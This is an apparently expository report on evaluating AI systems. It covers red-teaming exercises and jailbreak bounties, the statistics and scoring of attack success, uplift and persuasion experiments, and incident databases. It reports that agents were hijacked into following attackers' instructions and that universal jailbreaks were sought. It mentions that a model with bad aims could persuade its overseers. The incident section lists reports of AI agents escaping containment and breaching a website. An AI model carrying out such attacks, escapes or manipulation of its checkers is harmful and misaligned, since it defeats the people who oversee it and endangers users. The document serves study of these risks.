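In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, and 286 people, many of them also testers, scored the conversations. Doctors or other medical professionals scored the medical conversations, fact-checkers scored those on public affairs, and members of a targeted group normally scored those about that group. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and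 gave another rating.

Weidinger and colleagues also had people outside the targeted group score some conversations for comparison. Members of the group said the model had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. For outsiders, the figure is 30 percent in the paper's text and 39 percent in its table. Neither fits the table's separate outsider figures for hate speech and stereotypes, which are both 41 percent, because an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The overall gap may therefore be only about four points. The gap for hate speech is nine points (50 percent against 41) and is unlikely to be chance. The gap for stereotypes is three points and could easily be chance.

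Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and they weren't significantly more successful than outsiders. So the evidence supports matching hate speech scorers to the targeted group, but it doesn't support matching attackers.

The detailed instructions also helped reveal that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, particularly some groups of women of colour, although it wasn't more likely to do so about any one race or gender. Model cards are meant to include intersectional results because looking at race and gender separately can miss such differences.

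Weidinger and colleagues also sorted samples of up to 4,000 conversations from four sources into 20 topics. The table below combines some related topics.

| Topic | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR | Conversations that real users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, weapons and drugs | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Racism, sexism and hate | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Maths | 0.2% | 9% | 0.03% | 2% |
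| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and images | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

STAR's testers followed their instructions. More surprisingly, the last column shows that nearly a third of the conversations that real users flagged were about ordinary advice, which hardly came up in any of the three exercises. Users may flag a useless answer as readily as a dangerous one, so this doesn't prove that red teams ignore the worst harms, but it does suggest that people attacking a model use it quite differently from its customers.

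### Agents under attack, 2025

The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-team contests, held a much larger exercise between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Contestants tried to make agents carry out 44 specific harmful actions. The organisers kept the names of the 22 models secret during the contest. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and won $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

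About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, or one in 29. This rate can't be directly compared with the 35 percent of attempts in which Anthropic's 2022 models failed, because the testers, tasks, scoring and definition of an attempt were all different. The prize money averaged $2.77 per success, although contestants didn't share it equally.

NIST, the American standards agency, has described another Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents and make them follow an attacker's instructions. The participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack on every model.

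### Paying for results

Anthropic paid its crowdworkers whether or not they succeeded. An organization can instead offer bounties, which it pays only when someone finds a problem. Software companies have long offered bounties for security flaws, and in 2020 Miles Brundage and others proposed them for bias and safety problems in AI.

Twitter held the first well-known bias bounty at DEF CON in 2021. Users had complained that its program for cropping photographs favoured white faces. Twitter published the code and offered a first prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, showed that the program scored a face as more important when he altered it to look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned.

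At DEF CON in 2024, contestants competed for prizes by finding flaws that a model's card had missed. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that the organisers wanted a more procedural exercise than the previous year's search for single prompts. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, describes the 2024 contest as a search for major flaws. The contest made good use of the model card because testers could try to disprove its specific claims.

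Later bounties from frontier developers have concentrated on catastrophic misuse. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000, about seven times Twitter's first prize, for the first universal jailbreak that could get a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

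Bounties suit this sort of failure because a judge can usually check it quickly. Discrimination is harder to prove because one biased reply may be a fluke, so the entrant has to show a pattern across many people or photographs. Developers also learn little from a bounty about how common a failure is, because people who look for one without success usually don't send in their attempts.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

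Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a true success rate of 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out success rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

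The same formula gives the chance of finding a real failure. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success and a 37 percent chance of missing the failure.

| True success rate | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
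| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If people sent a popular model a million hostile requests, a 1 percent success rate would mean 10,000 successes. That might be tolerable if each success were a rude joke, but not if it were a usable plan for a biological weapon.

In practice the result is usually weaker than the formula implies, because attempts are seldom independent. In Anthropic's exercise, about 50 people made about 80 percent of the attempts, and some of them reused the same sentence with a word or two changed so they could finish more tasks. If 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas with ten versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 9.5 percent. Ganguli and colleagues did check that their main results weren't due to the most prolific testers.

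Attempts also differ in their chance of success, so a success rate depends on the testers as well as the model. Some of Anthropic's testers were much better than others, and a determined criminal may be better than any of them. The criminal can also keep trying after the exercise ends, perhaps with a method that nobody had thought of.

The failure rate also depends on whether an attempt means one reply or a whole conversation. An Anthropic tester who talked for four turns and saw two replies each turn would see eight replies. If each reply had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the conversation would have a 7.7 percent chance of containing at least one harmful reply. An organiser could report either the 1 percent rate per reply or the 7.7 percent rate per conversation.

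In a very large exercise, even a fairly strong model is likely to fail at least once. The contest that NIST described averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. If only one attempt in 5,000 worked, the chance of at least one success against a given model would still be about 98 percent. Every model in the contest failed at least once, but that result doesn't distinguish a fragile model from a fairly strong one.

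### Who decides whether an attack worked

The formula also assumes that the scorer recognises every success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by giving the same replies to eight automatic scorers: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four sets of instructions for a language model acting as judge.

One classifier gave a success rate of 1.9 percent for 520 replies from the older open model Llama 3, and another gave 7.7 percent. One of the researchers read the same replies and arrived at 5 percent. The classifiers' results also conflicted on whether Llama 3 was safer than Llama 2, while the human scores showed little difference between the models.

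OpenAI's moderation tool, which produced the 7.7 percent figure, has no category for misinformation, and most of the successful attacks it missed were requests for misinformation. It also counted dozens of refusals as successes, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A team that relied on this tool could overestimate the danger from weapons, which worries safety researchers, and underestimate the danger from misinformation, which worries ethics researchers.

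Across both models, the classifier that produced the 1.9 percent figure missed 21 of the 48 replies that the human had scored as successes. If a scorer misses that many, 300 apparently failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8 percent, instead of 1 percent. The human scores came from one person, though, so they may contain errors too.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A model may comply with a request but write something useless, such as a fake news story too absurd for anyone to believe. Wan and colleagues required fake news to be plausibly harmful, but for weapons or hacking they counted any reply that gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. Other researchers could reasonably choose differently, as long as they say so, but many don't. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition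 of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took their definition from earlier work or left the matter to the scoring model.

### Criticisms and replies

Some critics call red-teaming "security theater" because they think it reassures the public without making anyone much safer. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies advertise their red teams at product launches, while outsiders know very little about what the teams do. The critics have a point, since a few hundred failed attacks are little proof that a model is safe. But red-teaming can find faults that developers can then fix. Anthropic, for instance, used its crowdworkers' choices to train models that were harder to attack. The criticism is fair when a company cites red-teaming as proof of safety without saying what the testers looked for, how many attempts they made and what changed afterwards.

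Red-teaming can also hurt the people who do it. A tester may have to think like a sex trafficker or a racist, then read whatever the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with moderating social media, a job that has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. They add that testers may feel guilty about what they imagined. As companies pass the work to contractors overseas, workers may also have less job security and fewer legal protections.

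As precautions, Anthropic warned testers about upsetting material and let them choose their topics, and reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. In its surveys, people reported few negative emotions, and many enjoyed the work. But they were doing short tasks that they could stop at any time, so the surveys are weak evidence of how full-time testing for child abuse material affects people. The DEF CON organisers noted that nobody had used the therapists on call, and Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it.

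Automation could spare testers some of this. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that it can replace them and worry that companies will spend less on protecting those who remain. Someone also has to check the automatic scores, which can be badly wrong, as the eight scorers showed. There is little research on how red-teaming affects testers' mental health, so it's hard to say how common serious harm is.

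Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red-teaming is too narrow. They trace the practice to early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, and argue that its purpose was to question a whole plan, including its assumptions. AI companies mostly attack a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. Attacking a chatbot for an afternoon wouldn't reveal, for example, that staff ignore its warnings because there are too many.

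This criticism of what companies test seems right. But a red team that reviews every decision from the first idea to retirement is doing most of an organisation's risk management, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done the job well. A narrow test of a model can at least be repeated. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would require changes in how organisations work, that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, and that some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. Contests on agents partly address the criticism, because they test a model together with the tools it uses.

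For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had made or reused datasets of attacks. All had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Nineteen studied only single requests and replies, although a model may refuse a question at first and answer it later in the conversation.

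People who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories of harm as well. One interviewee favoured prompts about illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Interviewees also complained that two popular datasets, AdvBench and BeaverTails, contain many rewordings of the same request. This repetition is a problem for anyone who treats each prompt as an independent attempt.

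The dataset makers had practical reasons for using shared datasets and automatic scorers. Using the same prompts as earlier researchers makes results easier to compare, and one interviewee had run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. These reasons justify both practices, but they don't justify leaving other experts out of the decision about what counts as harm. The sample is also limited because only three interviewees worked in industry, so frontier developers may do better or worse.

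### After the testers go home

The two communities' exercises can both miss the same harm. STAR tested what a chatbot said about race and gender, and Gray Swan's contest tested what agents did. An agent that discriminates when sorting job applications could pass both, because it may never write anything offensive or take a forbidden action.

The testers who know most about a model may be the least free to talk about it. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, write in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often make red-teaming opaque. Employees may also find it hard to refuse an assignment.

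The developer is normally the main reader of the results. Ganguli and colleagues admit that organisations have strong reasons not to share their results, which can be embarrassing and might help people build more harmful models. Anthropic still released its data, and the DEF CON organisers published a report.

Outsiders seldom learn what a company does after a red team finds a failure. Tech Policy Press asked OpenAI to explain how it acts on red-team findings, and Gillespie and colleagues write that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find have been fixed. Twitter did act on complaints that its photo-cropping program was biased, but it had begun showing photographs uncropped before it invited anyone to attack the program.

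## Evaluating a system together with its users and setting

A red team tests how a model responds to people who are trying to break it. Most people use a model for other reasons, and whether it harms them depends partly on who they are, what they want and what they do with the answer. Sociotechnical evaluation tries to measure how these factors affect harm.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a structure for evaluating a system together with its users and setting in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Like earlier safety engineers, they argue that a system can be dangerous even when each part passes inspection.

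### Three layers of context

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and other technical parts, such as the training data and filters. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and most red-teaming belong to this layer. The human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works better for some groups than others and whether it changes what they believe or do. The systemic-impact layer covers society, the economy and the environment, as well as smaller systems such as a hospital.

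Evaluators can work through the layers in any order. For example, before anyone releases a new technology, economists could study how a similar older one affected jobs. Weidinger and colleagues think the model's developer should be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, while companies that build products on the model are best placed to study users. Governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic effects.

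### Misinformation at each layer

At the capability layer, a tester can ask a model questions and count the false answers. The TruthfulQA benchmark, for instance, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. But a false answer may not deceive anyone. Nobody is likely to believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but a real photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as evidence for a false claim.

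Experiments at the human-interaction layer measure what people believe after they see AI-generated misinformation. Several have found that it deceives people more easily than human-made misinformation. Experiments can also test remedies such as labels. Some research suggests that labeling one item "fake" makes people more inclined to believe unlabeled items. A company that plans to label AI-generated images would want to know whether its labels have this effect.

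At the systemic-impact layer, researchers might track public trust in the news or measure how much false synthetic material people come across. They usually have to wait until many people have used the system for some time. Sometimes they can find a natural comparison. One group compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

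In May 2023, an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the American stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that an image generator can draw a convincing explosion, but not that journalists would believe the picture or that investors would react.

### A framework from AI ethics

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) developed another framework in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They held two workshops with 30 experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, then invited 30 more researchers to improve it at the FAccT conference.

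Their framework has two parts. Seven categories apply to a base system, meaning one that nobody has yet adapted to a particular use:

- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance
- privacy
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

Five broader categories concern people and society: trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the environment.

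The two frameworks overlap a lot, but the one by Solaiman and colleagues has no separate layer for experiments with users. It also covers only harms that people have already documented or that follow directly from current methods. Weidinger and colleagues include harms they only anticipate, such as a model helping someone create a new biological hazard. They hope their framework can coordinate the work of the ethics and safety communities, and it seems better suited to this because a safety researcher would find little about weapons in Solaiman and colleagues' framework.

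Both groups also reviewed existing evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues collected all those they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found that few covered users or society. Three-quarters dealt with text, only four with audio and none with video. Even the better-covered harms had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent groups of people, 17 percent covered a single topic, the link between gender and occupation, and several tests of discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour.

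Solaiman and colleagues were more concerned about whose point of view the tests reflect. Evaluators sometimes test a multilingual system only in English, and developers often rely on their own company's tests. Bias tests have mostly covered the groups that American law and United Nations guidelines protect, which may not be the groups that face discrimination elsewhere.

### Why safety researchers began to study people

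Language models have beaten experts on some written tests of biology, but a high score doesn't prove that a beginner with the same model could do laboratory work. To find out, researchers measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already have. Weidinger and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2023, to measure how hard it is for people to use a model for harmful ends.

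In most early public uplift studies, participants planned an experiment on paper or looked up information. The few studies in a real laboratory were brief or had ten or fewer participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced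 was a stand-in. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

### What the laboratory trial can show

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all three. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 percent of those with language models and 19 percent of those with only the internet to do so.

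With only nine completions in total, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to pool the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimate that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They also estimate an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit.

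This is useful evidence against a very large effect on beginners, such as a fivefold increase, but it can't rule out a doubling, which is roughly what the trial was designed to detect.

The partial results look a little worse from a safety point of view. Of the people with language models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with language models than without. A real attacker would have more than eight weeks, so someone who gets further in that time may be more likely to finish eventually.

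Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy their own materials. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some of the tasks. The trial can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

The result applies to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill at using them both improve. The models were already at least six months old when they published the result in February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations since.

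### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study because a conversation takes minutes and needs no laboratory. It interests both communities because a campaign could use a persuasive model to mislead voters, and a model with bad aims could use the same ability on the people who are supposed to check it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that models might eventually become more persuasive than people because they can draft many replies and choose the best, have no reputation to protect, and never get tired.

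*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

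| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, compared with control | Extra shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

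The debaters, who included four world champions, had favourable conditions. They chose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at a debater's length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, they made about 12 factual claims in each conversation, down from 37. Stamina, one of the advantages predicted in 2023, doesn't seem to have mattered, because the human persuaders showed no sign of tiring. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*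 (2026) describes conflicting results on whether a model can also gain by tailoring its message to each person.

The effect of slowing the model down is a good reason to evaluate more than the model. The same models became much less persuasive under different chat settings, which a company could choose for its own product. A capability test of only the quality of their arguments could easily miss this.

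The experiments also partly address the misinformation example. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Evaluators therefore can't rely on readers to filter out a model's mistakes, at least in a short conversation with a stranger.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is rather uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

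When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up for people who use chatbots every day.

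### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Evaluators often want to measure something they can't observe directly, such as bias or danger, so they have to choose something they can count instead, which may be a poor substitute.

Weidinger and colleagues give an example from fairness research, in which a test for harmful stereotypes checked whether a language model associated certain pairs of words. One of the pairs was "Norwegian" and "salmon", which is a harmless association with a basis in fact. If a test contains many pairs like this, a developer could lower a model's bias score by removing harmless knowledge while leaving the harmful stereotypes in place. Solaiman and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests that flag true statements, such as that lactose intolerance is common in a particular population.

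In dangerous-capability evaluation, people often treat a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test as a sign that a model would help beginners, even though experts wrote the questions in technical language. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly for their scores on this and similar tests, but the models gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

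Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences. The written test may measure a model's knowledge well but reveal little about what a beginner can do with it, though it could still be a reasonable warning about what experts could do with it.

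Field experiments have validity problems too. The AI's effect was about 13 points if "persuasion" means a change of opinion right after a chat, but about 2 points if it means a change that lasts for most of a year. A report that gave only one of these numbers would be quite misleading, even though the number was accurate.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing the same harm in several ways and comparing the results. They also want evaluators to explain why they chose a measure and what it leaves out. This would help readers notice when two tests of "bias" measure different things, although it wouldn't make a bad test valid.

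### How much of this happens in practice

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has studied who tests for social harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly by outsiders. They used the seven base-system categories from Solaiman and colleagues. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly.

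Only the developer can say with authority where its data came from, how it treated its content moderators or what the model cost. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them.

Even this large study focuses on the model itself. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society because these depend on how someone uses the system. They also left out reports by the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which mostly concern other risks, such as biosecurity. So the study is good evidence that developers neglect the simpler social tests, but it can't show how often anyone studies the wider effects.

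NIST has tried to connect the layers in its ARIA programme, which combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing with ordinary users. The programme began with a pilot, and so far nothing comparable seems to cover every major release.

Two proposals with similar names aim to make evaluation results easier to use. One of them, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 68 papers on how people report evaluations and found three main problems: readers can't reproduce the results, have trouble finding and understanding them, and can't easily challenge them. It proposes a short card that lists a model's capability tests, safety tests and outside risk assessments. In the example cards for OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the space for outside assessments is empty, and the Qwen3 card has no safety results either. The card has no section for studies with users.

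*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published results automatically, so developers don't have another form to fill in. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the paper also gives the last figure as 101,955). About 96.5 percent of the results lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a model setting. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

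These are mostly capability tests, the cheapest and most common kind of evaluation. If readers can't tell whether two scores on the same benchmark are comparable, they will have even more trouble comparing studies of different users in different countries.

### Slow studies and fast releases

Studies with people are slow and expensive. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions and were paid for more than 22,000 hours in total. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and Hong and colleagues added both to it. The persuasion experiments took about seven months, and performance bonuses for the debaters and tournament winners alone came to roughly £28,000.

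A developer can get benchmark results the same day, but the methods that best capture real use are usually the least practical to repeat. Weidinger and colleagues call this a "realism trade-off". If a company had to run a year-long trial of each new model, a newer model would replace it before the trial ended.

But a slow study doesn't always go out of date when the next model appears. If a model can already out-argue expert debaters, its successors probably can too, unless developers deliberately hold them back. A finding that a model gives little help is much more likely to go out of date, because the next model may give more. This is a problem for the laboratory trial, because its most reassuring result is likely to go out of date first.

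Experiments can also reveal a cause that still applies when new models replace the ones tested. Given the finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims, evaluators can quickly estimate how persuasive a new model is by counting the claims it makes. They would still need an occasional experiment with people to check that the relationship holds.

Another compromise is to run a smaller study before release, as Anthropic has done in exercises with groups of 16 experts. These studies can produce results in time to affect a decision, but they're too small to detect modest effects. It seems sensible to run quick tests on every model and save large trials for harms where a wrong answer would have very serious consequences.

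Field studies have one advantage over benchmarks that partly makes up for the delay. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a test they run every week, but it's much harder to train it for the behaviour of 153 beginners in a laboratory.

### Who runs the studies and who acts on them

The largest experiments with people have been about biological weapons and persuasion. An ethics researcher could use the same methods to test whether hiring managers reject more minority applicants when they use an AI assistant, but developers' reports rarely include such tests.

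Specialist groups and public bodies do much of this evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute supported the persuasion experiments and employed several of the researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Members of the public usually take part only as subjects, although Weidinger and colleagues want the people a system affects to help decide what evaluators test.

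Policymakers and other researchers are the main readers of these evaluations. Both large studies report their results in detail, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share most of the persuasion transcripts, because they often contain personal data and somebody could use them to train a more persuasive model.

A worrying evaluation result has clearer consequences when it concerns weapons than when it concerns most other harms. A bad result on biology can cross a capability threshold. OpenAI has no such threshold for persuasion, so a finding that its model beats people in debates wouldn't by itself trigger a response. Systemic harms are even harder to act on. By the time anyone can show that trust in the news has fallen, people will have used several companies' models for years, and each company can blame the others.

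## Recording incidents in a shared database

Evaluators can only test for harms that somebody has thought of, so a system can still fail in other ways once it is in use. Incident databases record these failures so that other companies can learn about them and avoid repeating them.

Before 2020, people who wanted to learn from AI failures had to read through lists that a few individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), a searchable replacement for these lists. The database started with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press.

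McGregor had two models for the incident database. The first is a database that American aviation investigators keep of accidents, which involve substantial damage or death, and incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns them it is an accident. The second is a public list in which computer-security specialists number every known software flaw, so anyone can refer to the same flaw and add their own analysis.

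The numbered list suited the Partnership on AI, which ran the AIID at first, because its corporate and non-profit members often disagreed. In 2018 they couldn't agree to endorse a Google competition to reduce bias in image classifiers, because some doubted that anyone should improve computer vision for use on people. McGregor therefore designed the AIID to store the reports and let different groups add their own classifications. For example, a fairness charity could tag cases of racial bias, and a consultancy could tag the same cases by industry.

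### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can submit a public document, such as a news article or a court filing. The submitter enters its title, author, dates and full text, and marks it as describing either an incident or an "issue", a hazard that hasn't yet led to a specific harmful event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions for deciding whether something is an incident:

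- Did a specific event happen?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To judge cause, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause, but a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme doesn't qualify if it happened because of ordinary faulty access controls. An outage that thousands of chatbot users complain about doesn't qualify either, unless it did real damage.

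An incident counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously is a near harm, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually isn't. This rule is reasonable for an archive of harm, but safety researchers would also like to know how often a built-in safeguard was the only thing that prevented a disaster.

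At first, editors had no category for hazards. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the "issue" category after the review queue had accumulated two years of reports that failed the incident test. They also proposed "variants", which are new events in which the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons.

If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the new report to the existing record. A later lawsuit, recall or apology doesn't count as a new incident. Incident 3, for example, covers the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and already had 18 reports in 2020. Finding the right record can take several searches under different names and spellings. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest matches.

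For a new event, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the developer, the deployer (whoever used the system), the harmed party and the systems involved. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute, because they collect public allegations for the AIID and don't rule on whether they are true.

Classification is a separate step. One scheme in use is a harm taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The database displays some of its labels under individual annotators, as in AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that now runs the AIID, set out principles for admitting further schemes in AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025).

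### Four collections of incidents

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) downloaded all 874 incidents in the AIID on 13 January 2025. By 2026 incident numbers had passed 1,700, as the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists an incident 1719. The total number of incidents may be lower because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

The database most similar to the AIID is the AIAAIC repository, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management, kept a list with almost the same name, which was one of those McGregor wanted to improve on. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both the AIID and the AIAAIC repository as actively maintained and built mainly from news and trade media. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of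 mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose summaries are labelled "AI generated". MIT's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AIID's records instead of collecting its own.

| Collection | Source of entries | What gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly news | Events that pass the five questions, with issues kept separately | 874 incidents in January 2025; numbers above 1,700 in 2026 |
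| AIAAIC | Public submissions that editors review, mostly news | Incidents and controversies | Hundreds of incidents by 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Public reports, with machine-written summaries | Events labelled as incidents or hazards | At least seven entries for one intrusion in July 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The AIID | Incidents that the AIID has accepted | No larger than the AIID |

The OECD's seven entries concern a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later, and five more had appeared by 6 September. The last of these, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers both the break-in and the takeover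 of a German programming site. The AIID grouped 12 reports of the break-in under one incident number, 1604. A researcher who counted entries would therefore find seven incidents in the OECD's collection and one in the AIID.

### A wrongful arrest and an intrusion

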